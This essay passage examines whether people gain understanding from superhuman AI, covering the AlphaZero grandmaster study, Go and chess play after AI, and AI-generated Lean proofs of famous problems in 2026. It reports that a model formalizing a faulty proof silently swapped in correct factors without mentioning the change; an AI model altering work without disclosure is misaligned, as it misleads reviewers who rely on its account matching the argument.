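An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives the last score as 44 percent, which would be 7 of 16. The study is small in both versions. The official total is 36 to 48 puzzles per grandmaster, but this seems to count the studied puzzles twice, so each person saw only 24 to 31 different positions.

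Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterward. If studying had no effect and the puzzles were independent, chance would produce a difference this large roughly one time in 50. But nearly half of the gain came from the player who had solved none before studying. The other three went from 33 to 49 percent, which could plausibly be luck.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, but the evidence for this gain is weaker than their standard error of 0.12 suggests. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Results that vary this much imply a standard error of at least 0.3.

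### An idea that a grandmaster learned

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before studying it and two of four afterward. In one of the early puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The resulting positions are identical except that in AlphaZero's version the Black pawn has advanced one square.

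That pawn decides the game. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual point values (9 points for 6). White stands better because Black's king is vulnerable with the pawn advanced, but White would be lost if the pawn had not advanced.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice right in front of its own king. The grandmaster thought the queen move was useful but the pawn advance was "not natural."

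It is hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero uses tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to gain long-term advantages, often by improving where its pieces stand. They admit that this may not capture the concept, and that it is unclear what makes the examples a single concept in AlphaZero. The grandmaster learned to find some of the moves, but neither the players nor the researchers can confidently explain the idea behind them. The study tested whether people could apply a concept to new cases, which is only one part of understanding it.

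Five of the 13 concepts brought no gain. A position that illustrates another of AlphaZero's concepts suggests why a lesson might fail. White's queen and rooks point at a weakened Black king, and most players would capture a pawn and press the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Schut and colleagues describe this concept roughly as maneuvering pieces across the whole board. A player can remember the example, but attacking a weakened king is usually right, and she can't tell from the example or the description when it is wrong.

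The two declines may mean very little, since each concept had only four puzzles and a single puzzle changes the score by 25 percentage points. As possible reasons, Schut and colleagues mention that puzzles varied in difficulty, that some concepts may be harder to teach, and that players may have overthought. For example, a grandmaster who has just studied a dozen brilliant, unnatural moves might well reject a correct move that looks ordinary.

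### What else could have raised the scores

The grandmasters may also have improved partly because, after seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they learned to distrust natural moves and look for strange ones, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think it less likely for players of this level, who already look for hidden ideas routinely.

A control group would have helped to settle the matter. Some of the machine students trained on random positions as a control, but every grandmaster studied the concepts used in the final test. More world champions are hard to find, but the grandmasters could have served as their own controls by also taking tests on concepts they had not studied. If their scores had risen just as much on those tests, the improvement would have been general rather than specific to the concepts they studied.

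The grandmasters also solved different puzzles before and after. Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but with so few puzzles, one set could easily have been harder. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so a different move that was nearly as good counted as wrong. A player could also get better at predicting AlphaZero without winning more games, and the study did not track the grandmasters' later results.

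The result also shows little about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker program had already picked up from a few examples. The rest may be more foreign, and the knowledge that makes a program strong may be the hardest to put in human terms. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another network that plays like a grandmaster. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the center, in its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent.

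It is reasonable to treat the grandmaster study as a proof of concept, as its researchers do. Larger groups of players have also been learning from programs for years outside experiments, and their games are on record.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players were better than any program until DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its most famous move of that match, move 37 of the second game, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. In 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his reaction that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go." A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games, beat that version 89 games to 11.

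A free program of the same kind became available in early 2017. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that the quality of players' moves had been fairly stable until then. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and leveled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

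Shin and colleagues used Go players serving in the South Korean army as an approximate control group, because they had no access to the new programs. Players with access improved significantly while those in the army did not, which is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement.

Better moves alone don't establish what players learned. The same positions come up often in the opening, so a player can memorize a program's replies and choose better moves without knowing why they are better. *Hybrid social learning* reports that human moves have matched those of an AlphaGo-like program much more often since 2017, and suggests that people may be copying its solutions.

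Shin and colleagues also found that after the programs arrived, players made more moves that nobody had made before, and that these new moves were associated with better decisions. The players can't have copied these moves from other people, but they may have learned them from a program before the game.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analyzed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. Players' first two moves changed unusually fast around 2018, but within a few years the pace of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo. When he mapped the first 50 moves of a sample of games, he found that some existing families of openings had expanded a little but no new ones had appeared. Young Japanese professionals in the 1930s had changed the opening far more.

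Beheim's results make it unlikely that players improved just by switching to a new set of openings, though they may have memorized many refinements within the old families. A better way to distinguish memorization from understanding would be to judge only the moves a player makes after her opponent plays something unfamiliar. Her play should drop to its earlier level if she has only memorized the program's moves, whereas she should be able to adapt if she has understood them.

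Whatever human players learned, they remained far weaker than AlphaGo Zero. Beheim notes that no human Go player has reached a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. The formula may not hold for such a large gap, since researchers could measure AlphaGo Zero's rating only by having it play other programs.

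### Four decades of chess

Chess players have trained with computers for much longer. Bilalić and colleagues compared more than 11.6 million moves from tournament games played between 1985 and 2021 with the choices of a modern program, Stockfish 16. The moves were those of each year's 20 best players, 20 best under 20 and 20 best over 65, along with their opponents. The researchers left out the first ten moves of each game, which top players largely know by heart, so memorized openings should affect the results less.

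They expected the quality of play to jump twice, once in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet spread, and again in the late 2010s, when neural-network programs arrived. The best young players did improve suddenly around 1999. The best players overall improved gradually from the mid-1990s, leveled off in the early 2010s and got somewhat worse in 2020 and 2021. The neural-network programs had no visible effect on them.

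Even Magnus Carlsen fits this pattern. As world champion, he went 125 elite games without a loss from July 2018 to October 2020. During that run he called AlphaZero his hero and often sacrificed pieces for long-term advantages, much as AlphaZero does. But his play was most accurate, as measured by Stockfish, around 2012 and 2013.

He may still have learned something from AlphaZero. Some players have averaged 97 percent accuracy over a year, which left them little room to improve. His new style may also have led to harder positions, in which anyone would make more mistakes. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that faster time limits and playing from home during the pandemic may have contributed to the decline after 2019.

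Ratings have no such ceiling. The best human rating rose from Garry Kasparov's 2,720 in 1985 to Carlsen's 2,872 in 2013, and it was 2,872 again in 2019. The best program available to players reached 2,712 in 2002 and 2,872 in 2006, and Stockfish 16 is rated over 3,550.

The top human rating rose by about 5 points a year until 2013 and then stopped, while programs gained about 40 points a year between 2002 and 2006. A gain of 120 points roughly doubles a player's odds against the same opponent. At these rates, the odds doubled every 22 years for the best human player and every three years for the best program.

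People and programs get their ratings from separate pools, however, so we can't compare the numbers directly. A rating only reflects results against others in the same pool. Adding 200 points to every program's rating would widen their apparent lead over people without changing how they do against each other. The figures for programs are also hard to reconcile with one another. Bilalić and colleagues put the top programs at about 3,050 before the neural ones arrived and credit the new ones with fewer than 30 extra points, but the figure for Stockfish is 3,550. The trend within each pool is more reliable than the gap between the pools on any given date.

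### A boost that leveled off

The Go results look like a constant-factor gain, because players improved quickly when the new programs arrived and then leveled off. Top chess players kept improving for longer, while programs were catching up with and then overtaking them. Since the early 2010s, chess programs have kept getting stronger, but the best players' decisions have hardly improved.

An earlier study that Bilalić and colleagues cite may help to explain this. Gaessler and Piezunka found that practicing with chess computers helped only players who were weaker than the computer. A program therefore has to be better than its user to be useful, but once it is far better, extra strength seems to add little. In the earlier argument about machines that improve as teachers, the power a measures how much people gain when AI gets better, and it would be close to zero for recent chess programs.

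People who hold the hopeful view can reasonably reply that these programs got better at playing, but not at teaching. An ordinary chess program shows the best move and a number for who is ahead, but the player has to work out the reasons. A program that taught the ideas behind its moves might have a much higher a, and the grandmaster study is an early step toward one. Its researchers suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it responds. A grandmaster who preferred to attack could then find out why the attack fails, and perhaps learn when to regroup instead.

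### Why games may flatter human learning

People probably learn from machines more easily in games than in most other fields. The rules of chess fit on a page, and both players can see the whole position. A player who doubts a program's move can check it within minutes by playing out the position, while a biologist who doubts a program's hypothesis may need months of experiments.

A game also stays the same even if a player studies it for 30 years, whereas AI systems in mathematics can move on to new problems as soon as they have solved the old ones. If the best players stopped improving at a game that never changes, experts will probably find it harder to keep up with a growing subject.

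The students in the AlphaZero study were unusual too. Schut and colleagues chose world-class grandmasters because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn concepts beyond it. These players have spent most of their lives learning the chunks that a new idea can build on. Few subjects have as many devoted experts as chess, and a field that an AI system had just created would have no experts at all.

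Some of what chess programs can work out may be beyond even these experts. Computers have calculated perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the wins take hundreds of moves. A grandmaster can follow such a win and confirm that it works, yet see no purpose in most of the moves. The moves may follow a principle that nobody has found, or the only reason for them may be that every alternative fails.

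Schut and colleagues think their method could be a model for finding concepts in other AI systems, but they tried it only on AlphaZero. They could check a grandmaster's answer against the move of a program known to play better than any person. Nobody has an answer key that good for an open scientific question, so the method would be harder to use in science.

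## Can AI give scientists understanding as well as correct answers?

A computer can check a Lean proof of any length, so mathematicians can check answers even to problems that nobody has solved. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced Lean proofs about several famous open problems, including three of the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians now have answers that they trust but can't yet explain. These proofs are probably the best evidence so far on whether correct answers from AI also bring understanding.

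### A criterion and a test

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as fast-moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure inside, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often.

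The criterion depends on the scientist as well as the theory, so a theory can be intelligible only to specialists. A theory can meet the criterion without being fully understood, since someone with a good feel for its consequences may still miss an error in an argument for the theory.

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) used the criterion to distinguish three roles for AI, drawing on the literature and on stories from dozens of scientists. AI can be an instrument, like a microscope, that shows people what experiments can't yet reach. It can also be a source of inspiration, producing surprises that lead people to new ideas. In both roles, a person still has to turn the output into understanding. In the third, AI would be an agent that understands something itself and applies it in new settings, but Krenn and colleagues knew of no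 example. They described AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as an oracle that didn't directly provide understanding.

They also proposed a test for such an agent. A human or machine teacher explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions the two separately. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better across a range of situations, the teacher has understood the theory. A student who can explain the theory as well as the teacher has learned something too, so the same test could show whether people are keeping up.

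Krenn and colleagues leave aside whether the explanation is true, so a teacher and a student who share a mistake could pass the test. They also believe that a machine that truly understands something can always explain it to a person, even if the subject is far beyond what experts know. They give no argument for this, and people who expect machines to understand things we can't would deny it. Nobody appears to have run the test on any of the proofs from 2026.

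### Machines that gave people an idea

Computers have taught experts something in the second role. In one case Krenn and colleagues collected, a program searching for stable forms of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ instead of the dense packing of NH₃ molecules that researchers expected. The researchers recognized this as spontaneous ionization, a process familiar from the chemistry of acids and bases. Chemists now use the idea for other substances under high pressure without running a simulation.

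Another program, which searched for new quantum experiments, found one with far more entanglement than expected. Physicists worked out why and arrived at a new concept. A later AI system for quantum optics represented its experimental designs as graphs, which physicists could quickly interpret and apply elsewhere. In knot theory, mathematicians used an AI system to find signs of a link between two kinds of quantity that had never been connected, then proved new theorems about it.

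Language models have also supplied ideas of this kind. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reports mathematician Johannes Schmitt's statement that GPT-5 had solved an open problem elegantly, using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry. Other mathematicians had not yet reviewed the proof.

The scientific cases meet de Regt's criterion, because people can use the ideas without the computer. But they are successes that scientists chose to report, so they don't show how often AI produces this kind of understanding. In each case, the machine supplied a short hint or a surprising result that people could explain with concepts they already had. A long proof full of unfamiliar steps is much harder to follow.

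### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where some quantity becomes infinite and the equations stop describing the fluid. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen in three dimensions if a smooth outside force drives the fluid. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that a second model translated it into Lean in another 17 hours.

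People had already done much of the groundwork. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a program for producing singularities with irregular forces. In August, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI tools to produce singularities with smooth forces for two related systems of equations. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew of their approach, but OpenAI denies having used their prompts or proofs.

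OpenAI also published a 166-page manuscript. Two weeks later, mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) thought the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist at Oxford, said it was hard to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine and how the ideas fit together. He thought it could still help the field after "some serious re-writing."

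These complaints are about what de Regt's criterion requires. For instance, mathematicians have long known that a smooth force can't produce such a singularity in two dimensions. Someone who understood the new proof should be able to say which part of it would fail there, without working through 166 pages of estimates. A reader who can't tell the important steps from the routine ones has little chance of identifying that part.

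People working with AI can also produce poor writing. Alpöge and Buckmaster called the first draft of their AI-assisted work "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics." Buckmaster says he had to publish before the text was ready because OpenAI rushed out its answer.

Mathematicians generally accept OpenAI's result, but it leaves the best-known form of the question open. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) explains that the proof covers the two of Clay's four statements that allow an outside force, and that the problem without an outside force remains unsolved. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that on November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

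### When the proof and the paper differ

Mathematicians believe OpenAI's theorem largely because of the Lean code, but they would turn to the paper to learn why it is true. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the code and the paper contain different arguments.

Suppose someone wants to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and claims that it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 the first expression is 1 and the second is −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave a faulty proof of this kind to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the original argument is still wrong.

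One difference between the paper and the Lean code in the Navier–Stokes work is how smooth a function must be. The paper claims to control m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the function it comes from, while the Lean code uses m + 5. Both arguments break the function into waves and add up their contributions. Four extra derivatives shrink the contribution of a wave of frequency k by a factor of k⁴, but solving the equation can multiply it by k, which leaves about 1/k³ per wave. In two dimensions there are roughly k waves near each frequency k, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/k², which is finite. With its additional derivative, the Lean proof gets about 1/k⁴ per wave.

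This short calculation suggests that the paper's claim is right, but the Lean code proves only the weaker one. Elsewhere, the paper and the code give different bounds on the effect of pressure and derive them differently. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

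Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This claim concerns the worst case. Their work shows that people can compare particular passages with their translations, but this comparison has to be done by a person.

A mathematician who studies the paper may therefore learn an argument that nobody has checked. The argument that a computer has checked is in code that few people would want to read. It can make her certain of the result, but she can't assume that the paper explains the same argument.

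### 722 manuscripts at once

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 families of results. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error in one had invalidated the other two. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI lists 300 of the remaining 719 main results, or about 42 percent, as formalized in Lean.

Even those 300 need checking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains that before people rely on AI-generated Lean code, they should confirm that it states the intended theorem, compiles without errors, proves that theorem, and passes a check of its logic. When the post appeared on November 12, nobody had done this systematically for OpenAI's release. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code.

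None of these tests measures whether a person can follow the argument. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that a result is also valuable for its intuition, its techniques and the perspectives it opens up. She objected to asking researchers to check, without pay, a flood of proofs that may not have been written for people.

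### A proof that its checkers did not fully understand

On October 26 OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Physicists already trust the theory because its predictions are extremely accurate, but mathematicians want to know that its equations define something consistent. The Clay problem also asks for a proof that the theory has no massless particles, a property known as the mass gap. OpenAI didn't claim to have proved this part.

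OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private while they decided whether it was correct. They declared themselves satisfied on November 10 and released about a million lines of Lean code. They had confirmed that the code stated the right problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

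The mathematical physicist Peter Woit notes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee released the previously secret manuscript in late November, after a good deal of criticism. He is scathing about its contents and sees few new ideas in it.

Woit also disputes what OpenAI has proved. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes proofs that a theory exists in a weak sense unless they also establish its properties. He argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind and so doesn't solve even half of the problem. But the committee judged that the proof had cleared the existence part, and one of its members, Jaffe, wrote the official description with the physicist Edward Witten. More computer checking won't resolve this disagreement, because Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people have to decide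 whether it's the one they wanted.

The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten called it a very important milestone, but guessed that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have completed it by the 1990s. If he is right, the main obstacle was the amount of work, and mathematicians shouldn't expect every solution to contain a new idea, whoever finds it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

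The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, describes how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, consisting of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Their statement follows the four tests from the Xena post. Experts had already vetted how Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, states the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the logic. Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately checked all 175,187 files and found the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167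 年數學難題* (2026).

People can reasonably trust a check like this without understanding the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version of Lean's checker is unlikely to appear in another. Lean also follows strict logical rules, unlike the AI model whose work it checks, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistake.

Alpöge doesn't fully understand the proof. He wrote that he steered the project toward a promising approach but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admitted to limited mastery of some of the mathematics, especially higher-rank automorphic forms. He can still describe the overall approach and single out one of Claude's ideas, about how long to make a chain of steps called theta lifts. This is roughly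 what the layered view recommends, except that he has not yet been able to look inside every part.

He chose not to release an ordinary paper because he didn't want to attach a "slop writeup" to such a problem and thought he couldn't produce anything readable. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he also admits that the code is "full of garbage" and suggests that much of it may be unnecessary. Claude has since made the proof much shorter, but shortening the code doesn't explain the proof.

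By early December, no journal had published a complete human-readable account of the proof, and Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Early reviewers could still name a core idea, which is to adapt methods from the Weil conjectures, a related set of theorems, to the whole numbers. Clay has not decided whether to award the prize, which requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

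A second proof may soon allow a comparison. Alessandro Masullo worked on the hypothesis for nearly 12 years without AI, and a draft of about 900 pages became public on the same day as Alpöge's proof. The draft is incomplete, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it holds up, they could measure how long specialists take to learn each proof and how well those specialists can then use its ideas without help.

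### Attempts to explain the proofs

A few people have tried to turn these results into something others can learn from:

| Result | Who tried to explain it, and when | Help from AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularities in two systems related to Navier–Stokes | Alpöge and Buckmaster, about two weeks after Lean accepted their proofs | Heavy | Buckmaster is unhappy with the text but says the introduction has all the key ideas |
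| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | No full rewrite reported | None reported | Experts said after two weeks that they had learned little |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | A group that includes the scientists who proposed it, from October 26 | Starts from OpenAI's output | No finished explanation reported |
| Yang–Mills theory | OpenAI's committee, 15 days after the announcement | Other groups used AI agents to write explanations from the Lean code within hours | The committee confirmed the statement but did not fully understand the written proof |
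| Riemann hypothesis | Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, within two days | Not reported | A draft on the methods; a complete account is still missing |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a widely believed limit on how quickly computers can solve certain problems, and OpenAI claims to have disproved it.

The AI explanations of Yang–Mills theory appeared quickly, which shows that such documents now take little effort to produce, but not that they are accurate or that anyone has learned from them. Rubinstein's draft probably matters more, because he is a specialist who can be questioned about it. Nobody has reported testing readers of any of these explanations without letting them use AI.

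AI has clearly helped some researchers work with a proof that people wrote. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026) concerns flow through porous material. Its authors asked Claude to identify the key elements of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier argument and reproduce it. Claude first produced an overly complicated version that stayed close to the original. They then used Claude and another AI tool, Codex, to carry out their own ideas for adapting the construction, and left much of the bookkeeping to the models. They seem to have understood the argument well enough to change it, which is better evidence of understanding than a readable summary would be. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already found the argument and written it for human readers.

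Anthropic describes a similar effort on an earlier result that Claude found about Riemann's zeta function, which did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied the work to understand it and relate it to earlier research.

AI has sped up formal checking far more visibly than explanation. Thomas Hales spent years seeking acceptance for his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, because the referees couldn't certify all of it. Translating the proof into formal code took about 20 years of human work and some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. A checker gives a model instant, reliable feedback on a formal proof,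 but an explanation succeeds only if somebody learns from it, and finding that out takes time.

### What Tao thinks problems are for

The mathematician Terence Tao, another Fields medalist, argues that a fast solution can reduce understanding even if people later explain it. In his lecture "Math 2.0" at Caltech on October 9, he said that optimizing blindly for problem-solving is "now actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics." He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but are not the reason for the journey. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach mathematicians more than the final answer, so an AI system that goes straight to the answer may keep them from finding other ideas along the way.

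The Riemann hypothesis is an example. In March he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If the new mathematics is somewhere in 17 million lines of Lean, people have the answer but not the understanding they hoped to gain from it.

Solved problems can still guide exploration, however. Mathematicians often look for a second proof of a known theorem to see why it is true, and knowing that the theorem holds saves them from trying to refute it. Tao's worry is more convincing as a point about motives. Some young researchers might spend ten years on an open problem that would establish their reputation, but far fewer would spend ten years explaining a result already credited elsewhere. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science,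 said that OpenAI's model had already "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt.

### The Fields medalists and the laboratories

On September 11, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medalists, including Tao and Maynard, published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics." It criticized the gap between the aims of AI companies and those of mathematicians, and several thousand others signed it. Maynard said the episode could have shown how well people and AI work together, but had become a "scrappy, messy battle" because of human decisions.

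OpenAI responded on September 21 by setting up an independent advisory group of mathematicians to help it review and share results. OpenAI said the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue mathematics internally. The group can therefore improve how results reach people, but it cannot limit how many results OpenAI produces.

The October 26 release went further toward helping people learn. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI published its mathematical results for anyone to explain, asked outside experts to write about the computer science results, and left the physics material to the committee. OpenAI said it would seek no academic credit and that the experts would be credited for their explanations. This is a sensible answer to the problem of motives, but it is too early to know whether credit for explaining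 a result will count as much as credit for discovering it.

OpenAI's handling of the Yang–Mills proof worked against this. Woit reports in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) that the company's own mathematics advisers urged it to release the details immediately, but the manuscript stayed private for about another month. Many mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London on October 29 felt that the laboratories were not keeping their promises to be more open.

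Alpöge has said he intends to simplify and explain the Riemann proof. Brian Conrad, once Masullo's doctoral adviser, criticized him for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). But early release let others check the proof within a day and start studying it. Mathematicians would have had more reason to complain if he had withheld it until he had mastered it.

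### Keeping a record of what people understand

Heidari and Mohseni accept that results will often arrive before anyone can explain them, and want the scientific record to show when this has happened. They propose labeling each AI-found result as verified or understood, and having researchers disclose when an argument relies on a result nobody understands. Explaining such a result would count as research, which funders should pay for and universities should credit. Researchers would start with the results that would do the most damage if they failed and those that many other results depend on.

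On these terms, the Riemann hypothesis is verified but not yet understood. So is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem, although the accompanying paper is not itself verified. More than half of the 719 manuscripts have no formal proof to verify them. If each of the 372 families took one specialist three months to explain, the whole release would take 93 years of work, so setting priorities seems unavoidable.

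The obvious objection is that if AI could find a cure years sooner, more people would die if we insisted on understanding the research. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their labels determine only what counts as understood and don't restrict what people may use. Doctors could give a treatment that had passed clinical trials while others worked out why it helped. Heidari and Mohseni add that using what nobody understands also does harm, because people lose the ability to anticipate and correct its failures. In the extreme, they think human survival depends on being able to rebuild or replace the systems we rely on.

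They concede that an emergency could justify skipping the work of understanding, but only if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide democratically, researchers disclose the decision, and explaining the result takes priority afterward. They also admit that spending money to explain results that already work leaves less for finding new ones.

This reply is strongest in mathematics, where using a verified result doesn't reduce anyone's understanding. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that explicitly assume the Riemann hypothesis. A verified proof of the hypothesis would establish those theorems even if no one could explain the proof. The reply is weaker for an urgent medical question, where choosing between explaining one treatment and searching for the next could affect patients.

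Another objection is that scientists have always trusted experts whose work they couldn't follow, so trusting AI may be nothing new. Heidari and Mohseni answer that someone in the community still understands the expert's work, and others can question that person and hold them responsible. An AI system, however, might produce a result that nobody understands. A reliable system may be enough for knowledge, but they consider understanding an aim in its own right.

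People can question an AI system too, and often get quicker answers than an expert would give, but Heidari and Mohseni think this doesn't help unless people gain the understanding themselves. They also note that AI systems currently don't stake a reputation on their claims or face the sanctions that scientists do. Having a person take responsibility for a result isn't enough either. Alpöge put his name to the Riemann proof and answers questions about it, though he can't explain some parts of it.

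His case also shows that a yes-or-no answer is too crude. Heidari and Mohseni would have a paper state whether any human can explain why its result holds, although they recognize that understanding comes in degrees. A paper would be more useful if it listed the main steps, named someone who can explain each one without AI, and marked any that nobody can explain. Readers would then know where to direct their questions, and could see from the list of unexplained steps whether people were coming to understand more of the result.

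## Can AI do the work of making research understandable?

Marking the steps of a proof that nobody can explain is easy, but explaining them may take months. Researchers were behind on this kind of explanation long before AI systems began to write proofs. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) compares the backlog to technical debt, which programmers build up when they write code quickly and leave the tidying for later. The paper recommends distillation, which means rewriting research to make it easier to understand.

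### What research debt costs

AI Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* (2020) includes Olah and Carter's list of the forms research debt takes. Poor exposition means that nobody has written a good explanation of an important idea. Undigested ideas are still in their original rough form, without the analogies and language that would make them easy to understand. Bad abstractions and notation survive because fields often keep the first ones they develop. For example, physicists still call an object with extra electrons negative. Noise is the large number of papers competing for attention, many so badly explained that readers have to work to find their claims. Olah and Carter think experts suffer mainly from noise.

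"Research Debt" calls the effort of explaining and understanding ideas interpretive labor. An author can do more of it so that her readers do less. If she spends *a* hours explaining an idea and each of N readers spends *b* hours understanding it, the total is *a* + *b*N, so with many readers even a small cut in *b* saves a lot of time. Over 100,000 people read Olah's average blog post, so saving each of them one second saves almost 30 hours in total.

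Suppose a thousand people read a hard paper, and each loses 3 hours to confusing notation and missing explanations. If someone spends 300 hours on a rewrite that halves the loss, readers save 1,500 hours, for a net saving of 1,200. The rewrite would break even with 200 readers, but with only 50 it would take 225 more hours than it saved.

The time lost grows faster when researchers all need to follow each other's work. If everyone in a group of 10 writes one such paper a year and reads all the others, each person loses 27 hours. In a group of 1,000, each would lose 2,997 hours, more than a working year. Researchers cope by specializing, and fields split into smaller ones. If each person could spare 300 hours a year, a group could grow to 101 members before they could no longer follow all of each other's work. Halving the time lost on each paper would raise that limit to 201.

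### Why few researchers do it, and what happened to Distill

In the invented example, the person who writes the new version spends 300 hours and saves other people 1,500. Most good researchers can't justify taking time away from new results to do this work. Olah and Carter considered whether researchers avoid distillation because they want their work to look difficult, but didn't think this was the main reason. Many people would like to distill research, but they have no career path, few places to learn and few reliable jobs, because their colleagues don't see it as a real contribution.

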